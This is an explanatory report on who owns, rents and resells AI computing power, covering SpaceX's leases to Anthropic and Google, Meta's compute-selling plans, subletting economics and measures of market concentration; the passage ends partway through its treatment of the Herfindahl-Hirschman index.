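# Who controls AI computing power, and who answers for it when spare capacity is resold

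## How AI computing power is owned and rented

AI computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. A few large technology companies own most of it. The developers of the best-known models often own little. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent the vast majority of what they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds the world's AI chips. A large rental market has grown to serve such developers. In 2026, companies that had built capacity for their own models began to rent some of it out too, in some cases to direct rivals.

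### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, the arithmetic that AI models run on. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium series. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and the largest projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At the AI companies for which a breakdown exists, chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of all spending. Even developers with the money cannot always get chips, since demand still exceeded supply in November 2026. A developer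 that cannot buy enough chips has to rent them.

The largest models need many chips. Operators mount these in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall, and connect many racks into a cluster, a group of machines that can work on one task. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the rack's processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. AI sites therefore pipe liquid coolant to the chips, while older sites use fans and air conditioning.

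Clusters do two main jobs. Training produces the model: for weeks on end the chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Epoch AI puts the cluster behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from the developer xAI, at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and reckons that a tablet computer would have needed some 400,000 years for the same work. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens every time somebody sends it a request. One request takes very little computing, but a popular model receives them around the clock. (Developers also use a good deal of compute for experiments that never become products.)

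Training a model requires one large block of closely connected chips for a limited period, whereas running it requires smaller groups of chips for as long as the product exists, with demand that rises and falls over the day. The renter does not need to be near the machines in either case. Epoch AI estimates that a thousand-word reply takes around ten seconds to generate. A signal takes about an eightieth of a second to travel from Texas to New York. A company can therefore rent chips on another continent without its users noticing the delay.

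### Counting capacity

The simplest measure of a cluster's size is its number of chips, but chips differ so much in speed that the count means little without knowing the chip model. A second measure is electrical power. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outside researchers often estimate computing capacity from a site's megawatts or a developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) takes this approach.

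A data centre's capacity in megawatts can be misleading because it may cover the whole site or only the chips. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The whole site draws roughly twice what its chips do, according to Epoch AI, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. A capacity of 100 megawatts therefore means about 50,000 such chips if it covers the whole site, or about 100,000 if it covers only the chips. On average, large AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

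The third measure tries to put all chips on one scale. It takes the H100 as the yardstick and compares peak speeds:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI compares a chip's speed with an H100's by counting operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits AI work. If the chip doesn't support that format, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 50,000 TPUv7s count as about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

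The H100-equivalent is the best common unit available and works well enough for comparing whole companies' fleets, but it is a poorer guide to how many users a fleet can serve. Running a model (inference) depends on memory and the links between chips as much as on arithmetic, so Li (2026) proposes a separate index for inference in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over one year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be worth quite different rents to a tenant running a model.

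### From chip owner to end user

Several firms may stand between a chip and the person who benefits from it. An invented example shows how.

Harrow Capital, an investment fund, buys 8,000 AI chips. It is the chip owner, but it has no building for them and does not want to run them. Ostler Sites, a data-centre operator, has the building, the grid connection and the cooling plant. The chips draw about 8 megawatts and the whole site about 16. Tarn Cloud is the compute seller, although it owns none of the chips. It leases them from Harrow, pays Ostler to house them, and rents them out.

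Tarn's largest customer is Quill, a tenant that makes translation software. Quill signed a three-year contract for 4,000 chips because it planned to train a large model of its own. A year later, it finds that a smaller model is good enough and that 1,500 of the chips are mostly idle, so it rents those to a start-up named Fennel. Quill is still Tarn's tenant, but it is now also a reseller, and to Fennel it is the compute seller.

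Fennel, the model developer, trains a language model on the 1,500 chips and then runs it on the same chips. Its business customer is Bramley Mutual, an insurer that pays for each request and builds the model into the chat window where policyholders report damage. The end user is a policyholder with a burst pipe who types a question into that window.

Her question goes from Bramley's website to Fennel's model. The model runs on chips that Harrow owns, in a building that Ostler operates, under a lease that Tarn holds and a reservation that Quill has partly passed on. Her premium passes back along the same chain in ever smaller portions. The arrangement depends on six contracts, each binding only its two parties. Harrow has no agreement with Fennel and may never have heard of it. Outsiders know even less, and Epoch AI's researchers often cannot say for certain who is using the compute in a large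 data centre once it is running.

Few real chains have a separate firm at every link. Google designs chips, owns them, rents them to outside customers and develops models in its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. As a result, Google DeepMind has no access to much of its parent's compute. Microsoft owns a very large fleet of chips and also rents capacity from smaller providers to resell to its own customers, so it is chip owner, tenant and reseller at once. Several parties can also share a single role. Developers and outside investors sometimes own a data centre jointly through a company set up for the purpose. Epoch AI expects this arrangement for Hyperion, a large site being built by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Epoch AI therefore assigns ownership without a strict legal test, and credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it rather than the developer that uses it.

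### What a tenant pays for

Tarn and Fennel both charge for the use of the same chips, but Tarn sells raw capacity and Fennel sells a hosted model. Tarn maintains the machines, and the tenant installs whatever software it likes, trains models if it wants to, and keeps its own data. Bramley sends text to Fennel's system and gets text back without managing any machines, usually at a price that depends on the amount of text. Fennel's own software handles every request, so Fennel can check what customers ask for. Tarn can see that its chips are in use, but it can learn very little from that about what they are being used for.

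Large sellers of computing power tend to rent out raw capacity and also sell access to models they host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do both through their cloud businesses. They host models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. A developer may therefore rent chips from a company that also sells access to the developer's model.

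Contracts for raw capacity differ mainly in how firmly they bind the two sides. Under a long reservation, the tenant commits to a fixed number of chips for a fixed period and pays whether or not it uses them. Lambda, an American compute seller, offers clusters of 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs on terms from a week to several years. A reservation gives the tenant certainty and the seller income it can borrow against, but the chips may become outdated during the contract. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a three-year contract can cover most of the period in which a chip is used to train frontier models.

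On-demand rental carries no such commitment. The tenant takes machines by the hour or the minute, pays a higher rate, and risks finding none available. The third form, interruptible or "spot" rental, is the cheapest. The seller rents out machines that would otherwise sit idle and may take them back at short notice for a better-paying customer. Spot rental suits work that can save its progress and resume later, such as processing a large archive, but it suits a chat service poorly because users would notice the interruptions.

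Reservations create much of the opportunity for resale. A tenant that has committed to pay for three years but finds after one that it needs less capacity has a strong reason to look for someone to take over the remainder, if its contract allows that.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

The industry sorts the main holders of compute into two groups. One group, the hyperscalers, consists of the companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some usages, Oracle). Most of them rent out capacity, but they also supply their own AI laboratories and run products such as search and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI could not establish which of these uses takes the most compute. The uses compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI points to reporting on Google's struggle to divide its compute among cloud customers, Google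 DeepMind and everything else.

Neoclouds are newer than hyperscalers. Matsumoto (2025), in *Neoclouds vs. Hyperscalers*, defines them as cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity by Epoch AI's count. Other well-known neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Many smaller companies also rent out GPUs, and Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 providers. Matsumoto observed in April 2025 that neoclouds competed on price, performance and having chips available, and expected the last advantage to fade as supply caught up, but supply had still not caught up a year and a half later.

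In practice, what owners can do with a chip that nobody rents separates the groups more than their size does. A hyperscaler can use the chip in its own products, while a neocloud can usually only lower the price or leave the chip idle. Some owners belong to neither group, including national laboratories, companies that buy their own chips to keep data private, and the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Governments outside the United States support these projects, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

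Meta is an awkward fit in its group because it has one of the largest fleets in the world but no established cloud business, and it rents additional capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in July that Meta was exploring the sale of compute, according to Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026). The plan covers both computing power and access to models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Plans Cloud Business to Take on Big Tech Rivals* (2026). If the plan goes ahead, Meta will compete with neoclouds of which it is a key customer, as The News International noted in *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026).

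Arrangements like this increase the number of firms selling computing power, but that alone does not show whether resale weakens or strengthens the position of the few large owners. When Quill rents its idle chips to Fennel, a start-up, Fennel gets capacity it might not have found elsewhere, and Tarn is no longer the only firm offering those machines. The chips still have the same owner, though, and if Quill later launches a product like Fennel's, Fennel will depend on a rival for the computing power it needs to compete.

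Downstream use is whatever the tenant, the tenant's customers and anyone after them do with rented compute. Suppose another of Fennel's customers uses the model to write thousands of false insurance claims. Harrow, Ostler, Tarn, Quill and Fennel each supplied part of what made the fraud possible, but only Fennel dealt with that customer. Which of them should have known about the fraud, and which has to answer for it?

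## What counts as spare capacity

Companies that rent out compute often call it spare, unused or excess. They use these words for at least four situations: a machine is idle for an hour, its owner has bought more machines than its plans require, the owner has bought machines that suit its work badly, or a tenant has reserved machines it no longer needs.

In each case the holder, whether owner or tenant, weighs what somebody else would pay for the machine against what it could do with the machine itself. Spare capacity is therefore compute that its holder offers to others because it is worth more rented out than kept for the holder's own use. As an inequality, a holder gains from renting out when

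rent − cost of renting out > value of the holder's own best use

The cost of renting out includes support staff, any broker's fee, and the risk that the holder will want the machine back before the contract allows. The value of the holder's own use includes both present and later benefits, since a developer training a model earns nothing from the chips until the model is ready. The inequality can hold even when a machine is busy all day with its owner's work, if it would earn more from a tenant.

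### Four reasons to rent out a machine

Fennel, the fictional start-up that runs an insurer's chat service, has machines that are idle for an hour at a time. Few policyholders use the service at 3 a.m., so many of Fennel's chips are then worth close to zero to it. Because Fennel needs them again in the morning, it can offer them only on interruptible terms, which are no use to a developer that needs thousands of chips for months.

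Spare capacity lasts longer when the owner has more than it plans to use. Companies commit to data centres well before they know how much computing their products will need, and some will overestimate. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that for 2028 and beyond, the company is securing land and power now and leaving the decision to buy chips until later, which limits that risk. An owner that has already bought too many chips can rent them out for months or years, until its own demand catches up.

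If a machine doesn't suit its owner's work, growth in the owner's business may not make it more useful. The chips may be too old for the owner's next model, or the links between them too slow. These limits may not matter for another company's work, so a tenant may value the machine far more than its owner does.

A tenant with an unwanted reservation has the simplest decision, because any rent above the cost of subletting is better than leaving the machines idle.

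### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic

One large lease, whose terms are public in unusual detail, shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok models and runs the data centres Colossus 1, in Memphis, and Colossus II. In early May 2026 it agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, but gave no price.

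The price became public two weeks later because SpaceX had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share offerings, before selling shares to the public. According to the passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service.

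*Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), traces how the terms changed after that. By the final prospectus of 12 June, the lease covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, and either company could end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic would pay between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion over the full term, but its firm commitment was only for the first three months plus the 90 days' notice, about half a year, or $7.5 billion at the full rate. Musk called it a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

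SpaceX and the press gave different reasons for the lease. SpaceX told investors that the lease let it "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure" while keeping the option of moving that capacity back to its own projects, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). By that account, SpaceX had more capacity than it planned to use. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that describes machines poorly suited to SpaceX's needs. SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, but signals between them were delayed. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's newer sites use only Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

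These faults matter much more for training than for running a finished model (inference). In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and exchange results before starting the next, so the slowest chip or link holds up all the others. Inference runs on small groups of chips that don't have to wait for each other, so one group can use older chips and another newer ones, and each request goes to whichever group is free. A site that disappointed SpaceX for training could therefore still serve Claude's users well. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that Anthropic would use Colossus for inference, which fits Bloomberg's account.

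Poor fit explains only part of the lease. Colossus 1 accounts for more than 220,000 of the 325,000 GPUs in the June terms. If both counts are right, roughly 100,000 of the rest are at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. Neither old links nor mixed chips explain why SpaceX rented those out. SpaceX's own explanation, that it had unused capacity, is more plausible for these chips, or Anthropic may have offered more than they were worth to SpaceX at the time.

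The lease then grew. Reuters saw draft papers for Anthropic's share sale that gave the lease a maximum value of $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Anthropic wrote that it had made and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May. It also wrote that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this is 2.48 times the June rate. Both companies still have the right to terminate with 90 days' notice, but neither can use it until initial periods end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another.

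This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that SpaceX was only renting out leftover capacity. A company with one unsuitable data centre can rent it out only once. To supply Anthropic on the October scale, SpaceX had to assign it many more machines or charge much more for the machines Anthropic already had, and probably did some of both.

### Google's lease and the price of a GPU-hour

SpaceX signed a second large tenant within weeks of the first. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30.4 billion in total, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the chips. If it missed that date and a one-month grace period, Google could cancel the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. After 2026, either side can end the contract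 on 90 days' notice.

Google was renting computing power from SpaceX, a competitor, while renting out capacity of its own. This is surprising given the size of Google's fleet, but a spokesperson for its cloud business said the deal would help Google meet demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

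The two leases differ greatly in size, so a fair comparison needs a common unit. The usual one is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. An average month has 730 hours, which gives

price per GPU-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of GPUs × 730)

Anthropic's June terms work out to about $5.27 per chip-hour ($1.25 billion a month ÷ 325,000 chips ÷ 730 hours), and Google's to about $11.46 ($920 million a month ÷ 110,000 chips ÷ 730 hours). On these figures, Google pays more than twice as much per chip.

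The two companies' chips may be very different, so it does not follow that Google struck a bad bargain or that SpaceX favoured Anthropic. Anthropic's share includes H100s and H200s as well as the newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The published terms of Google's lease give a number of Nvidia GPUs without naming the model. If the chips Google leases are on average about 2.2 times as fast as Anthropic's, the two companies pay the same for each unit of speed. Google's own TPUv7 is faster than the H100 by about the same factor.

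The fees also pay for more than GPUs. Anthropic's lease includes ordinary processors, high-speed networking and exabyte-scale storage (one exabyte is a billion gigabytes), according to a revised SpaceX prospectus quoted in *SpaceX*, from the newsletter robonomics. Google's lease also includes "supporting infrastructure", but outsiders do not know how much. A tenant that takes more storage and faster links with each GPU will appear to pay more for the GPU itself.

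Contract terms also affect the price. Google could cancel if SpaceX delivered late, and SpaceX may have charged for that protection, whereas Anthropic took over a data centre that was already running. The calculation also assumes that the tenant can use every chip every hour of the month. If Anthropic kept its chips busy 70% of the time, each hour of actual work would cost it about $7.53.

Nobody can work out a reliable hourly price for the October terms without knowing how many GPUs they cover, but the two earlier prices give a possible range for that number. If the first 325,000 chips still cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, the remaining $1.85 billion would rent about 481,000 more at Anthropic's June price, or about 221,000 more at Google's.

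In September, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, announced another contract, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, with an unnamed customer, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). The table lists these terms.

| Tenant and date of terms | Monthly fee | Nvidia GPUs | Start of the right to give 90 days' notice | Price per GPU-hour |
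|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 | after the first three months | $5.27 |
| Google, June 2026 | $920 million | about 110,000 | after 31 December 2026 | $11.46 |
| Unnamed customer, September 2026 | $1.11 billion | not stated | not stated | unknown |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | about $3.1 billion at full delivery | not stated | January and March 2027 | unknown |

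Even the lower hourly price is high compared with the cost of a chip. At $5.27 an hour, one GPU brings SpaceX about $3,850 a month, so nine months' rent would cover the $34,000 an H100 cost at release. The payback period is longer in practice because the rent also has to cover the building, electricity, network and newer, more expensive chips. Still, this income helps explain why companies that bought chips for their own models began to think about renting them out.

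### Meta's plans and its talks with Anthropic

Meta was one of those companies. On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was building a cloud business to sell excess AI capacity. According to the summary in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026), the plan was at an early stage, and Meta had not yet decided whether to sell hosted models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, or raw capacity, as CoreWeave does. A new unit, Meta Compute, would run the business under Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, and two other executives.

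Anthropic emerged as a possible first tenant two weeks later. It was in preliminary talks to rent computing power from Meta for two years, for more than $10 billion in total, paid monthly, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026), citing a New York Times report. That is at least $417 million a month, a third of what Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX under the June terms. ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026) adds that Anthropic had approached Meta in June about a data centre in Georgia and that a deal was not guaranteed.

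Meta's executives told investors on 29 July that the company had less computing power than it could use, although the press described its capacity as "excess" or "spare". Mark Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Li said that Meta was short of supply and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. Even its established business, the apps and advertising, had many profitable uses for additional chips.

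Zuckerberg nevertheless saw an opportunity in selling compute, because other companies were offering "a significant premium" over what Meta had paid for its capacity. Doug Anmuth, a JP Morgan analyst, asked why Meta would sell capacity while also buying it from other providers, and suggested that the reason might be timing, or a difference between training and inference chips. Zuckerberg instead described a portfolio in which Meta would sell some compute now and use the rest to build products that might earn more later. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because he expected a much higher margin on AI services than on computing power alone.

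Capacity is spare if Meta can earn more by renting it out than by using it. The purchase price doesn't affect this comparison because Meta has already paid it. In an invented example, a chip costs Meta $3 an hour to own, a tenant offers $5, and the same chip would bring in $8 an hour by improving Meta's advertising. Meta then earns $3 less for every hour it rents the chip out, even though the rent exceeds the cost of owning it. Zuckerberg's remarks imply that most of Meta's chips would earn more inside the company than from tenants, and that a smaller part of the fleet might not.

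As of early December 2026, it is unclear what came of either the plan or the talks. Zuckerberg had promised to share more soon. In October, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) covered Meta's next quarterly results in detail but did not mention a business that sells compute. This is weak evidence that Meta dropped the plan, since it could have kept working on it without mentioning it. Anthropic may need the Georgia site less now that it has secured so much more capacity from SpaceX, but it may equally want both.

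### Subletting and brokers

The companies in these cases mostly own the capacity they rent out. A start-up that owns no chips but has a long reservation can face the same choice. Suppose the invented tenant Quill pays Tarn Cloud $3.00 per GPU-hour for the chips it has reserved. The 1,500 chips it no longer needs cost it about $3.3 million a month if they sit idle.

Quill has no sales team for computing power, so it goes to a broker. The broker looks for a company that needs about that many chips for about that long, checks that the company can pay, and negotiates the price. Suppose the going rate has fallen to $2.20 and the broker keeps 5% of it. Fennel pays $2.20, Quill receives $2.09, and Quill's monthly loss on the 1,500 chips shrinks from about $3.3 million to about $1.0 million.

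Tarn may object to this, because Quill can charge less than Tarn does for identical machines, since it owes Tarn the $3.00 either way. Every start-up that rents from Quill might otherwise have rented from Tarn. A seller in Tarn's position therefore has a reason to forbid subletting in its contracts or to require its consent.

The legal form determines who carries the risk. In a sublet, Quill remains Tarn's tenant and must keep paying even if Fennel goes bankrupt. Tarn could instead agree to transfer the reservation, making Fennel its direct customer in place of Quill. The broker may also rent the whole block from Quill and divide it among several small customers. It then acts as a reseller rather than a go-between, and loses money if it cannot rent out enough of the block.

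Suppose the going rate rises to $4.00 instead. After the broker's 5%, Quill receives $3.80 and makes $0.80 on every GPU-hour. If some of the 2,500 chips it still uses run experiments that bring in less than $3.80 per GPU-hour, Quill gains by cancelling those experiments and subletting the chips too. More of its reservation has then become spare, even though its needs have not changed and none of these chips was idle.

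It is hard to establish how common such sublets are. The terms of the SpaceX leases became public largely because SpaceX and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares and had to inform investors. Private start-ups have no such duty, and they and their brokers have little reason to publish prices.

### Renting out compute while short of it

Quill's second sublet is invented, but the real sellers also appear to rent out capacity, or consider it, when they or their customers cannot get enough. This makes sense if sellers decide what is spare based on price, but not if "spare" means "idle".

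In May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed its Anthropic contracts as exhibits to the prospectus, which it would have had to do if its business depended substantially on them. SpaceX replied on 1 June, according to Cape Fear Advisors, that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use it for its own models. Yet SpaceX described the same machines to investors as unused. Both descriptions can be true because the chips were worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic, and other companies would have taken them if Anthropic had not.

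Meta was in a similar position in July, although it had not yet rented anything out. In one call, Li described Meta as short of supply and also listed the direct sale of compute, "given outsized market demand", among the ways to earn a return on its data centres. Google was renting from SpaceX because it needed more capacity to meet demand, while still renting out its own, including to Meta.

All these statements come from companies with something to gain. SpaceX wanted to keep its contracts out of the public file, so it had reason to stress how easily it could replace Anthropic. Zuckerberg was speaking to investors who doubted that Meta's spending would pay off, and offers above cost reassure them whether or not Meta ever accepts one. Neither company has published what its chips earn in its own products, so even where outsiders can see the rent, they can't check how it compares with those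 earnings.

The definition can be tested, although it might seem to fit every lease without explaining any of them, since a company that rents out a machine presumably preferred the rent. If price decides, holders should offer more capacity as rents rise and want it back when their own uses become more valuable. SpaceX prepared for the second case by keeping the right to move the capacity to its own projects. In October it gave up part of this freedom by agreeing not to cancel before early 2027, in a deal that also brought it far more money. A company that left machines idle while turning down good offers would be evidence against the definition, unless it was saving the machines for later use.

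A company under financial pressure may rent out chips that a richer one would keep, even if both expect the same eventual profit from using them. Rent arrives every month, whereas a new model may take years to pay for itself or may never do so. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in a single quarter, The Deep Dive reports. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut. The amount of spare capacity therefore depends partly on how patient investors are with the companies that hold it.

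The word "spare" stops being useful when a company's business is renting out its chips. A neocloud such as CoreWeave has no use of its own for them. SpaceX is moving in that direction. It signed its lease with Google almost four months before the deadline for delivering the chips, and its lease with the unnamed customer about three months before the start date. Anthropic alone provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX expects between $300 billion and $500 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts in operation.

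A practical test for such a company is whether it would have bought the chips without the tenants. SpaceX would have bought those in Colossus 1, since it had tried to use the site for Grok before renting it out. Whether SpaceX would have bought the capacity it is adding for Anthropic, Google and the unnamed customer is much less certain. But it could still use those chips for Grok if a tenant left, and the 90-day clauses would let it take them back. As long as Grok is a realistic alternative use, the capacity is spare under the definition, even if SpaceX bought it with a tenant in mind.

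## Measuring concentration: owning, controlling and using compute

Concentration is the degree to which a market's capacity or sales lie with few firms. Measuring it requires deciding which firm each chip counts towards, and a rented chip could count towards several. At a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has no known stake in the site. In March 2026 it held about 510,000 H100-equivalents, which would count towards Oracle if measured by ownership and OpenAI if measured by use.

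One could also count control, the power to decide who gets the chips and what runs on them. Under a lease, the owner picks the tenant, the tenant decides what to run, and the owner chooses again when the lease ends. Hosted models divide control differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines. If those machines counted as OpenAI's, its total would rise by around 25%, and by 50% at most, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

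Control is harder to measure than ownership or use because it depends on contract terms that companies rarely publish. The best available data cover ownership and use.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. In round numbers, Google held 5 million, Microsoft 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle 1 million. Nearly 4 million of Google's came from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total.

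There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. The division is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which stayed with the companies that designed them. Nvidia has many more customers, and it tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest ones as a group. Epoch AI works out each company's share from analysts' estimates and the buyers' own investment figures. For 2025, it assigns Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%.

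These shares slightly understate how many chips the hyperscalers get, because they pay about 5% to 10% less for a server than neoclouds do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

When *h* is one half, a 5% discount gives a factor of about 1.03 and a 10% discount gives about 1.06. Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor.

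The largest gap in the data is the group of owners that Epoch AI calls "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Neoclouds may own most of that, but no full breakdown exists. Smuggled chips are also counted in this group. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, and assumes that they came through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If that is right, China's true share is higher than 5%, but the hyperscalers' 71% stays the same.

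Epoch AI warns that the common unit also introduces error. Google's lead depends on TPUs, so giving more weight to memory could widen or narrow that lead.

According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The latest figures in the two versions differ by about four percentage points, half the increase the newer version shows over nearly two years. Both versions show the share rising, so the direction is more certain than the exact figure.

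The estimate stops at December 2025, and no newer one seems to exist. Ownership has probably changed since then. Anthropic, which had owned almost no chips, ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUv7 chips from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more computing power than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

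### Who uses the chips

The frontier developers, which make the most capable models, use a smaller share of the world's compute than their prominence might suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them and counts all the compute they use for research, training and running their models. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
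|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share depends on how many chips were running, because chips take time to install after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half.

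The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, AI for images, biology and robotics, and the recommendation systems of companies such as Google and Meta. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside tenants and sells Google's own Gemini models to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as search. The range for DeepMind is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips.

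By these figures, use is more widely spread than ownership. OpenAI, the largest user in the table, had about 11% of the running chips, whereas Google owned about a quarter of all chips. However, the table covers laboratories, while the ownership data cover whole companies. If half of Google's running chips served its own laboratory and products, Google as a whole would have used about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI.

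Use may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The two companies' share passes 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, in what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration. The growth would become harder to sustain as less of other users' capacity was left to take over. If the two companies kept renting, a few companies would then be using most of the world's compute, rented from a few owners.

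### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The combined share of the five largest owners is a crude measure of concentration. It would still be 71% if Google held 67% and the other four held 1% each, although that market would be very different. Competition authorities therefore often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

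Squaring gives large firms more weight. The index is close to zero in a market with thousands of tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. In the imaginary case where Google holds 67%, the five companies alone contribute 4,493 points.

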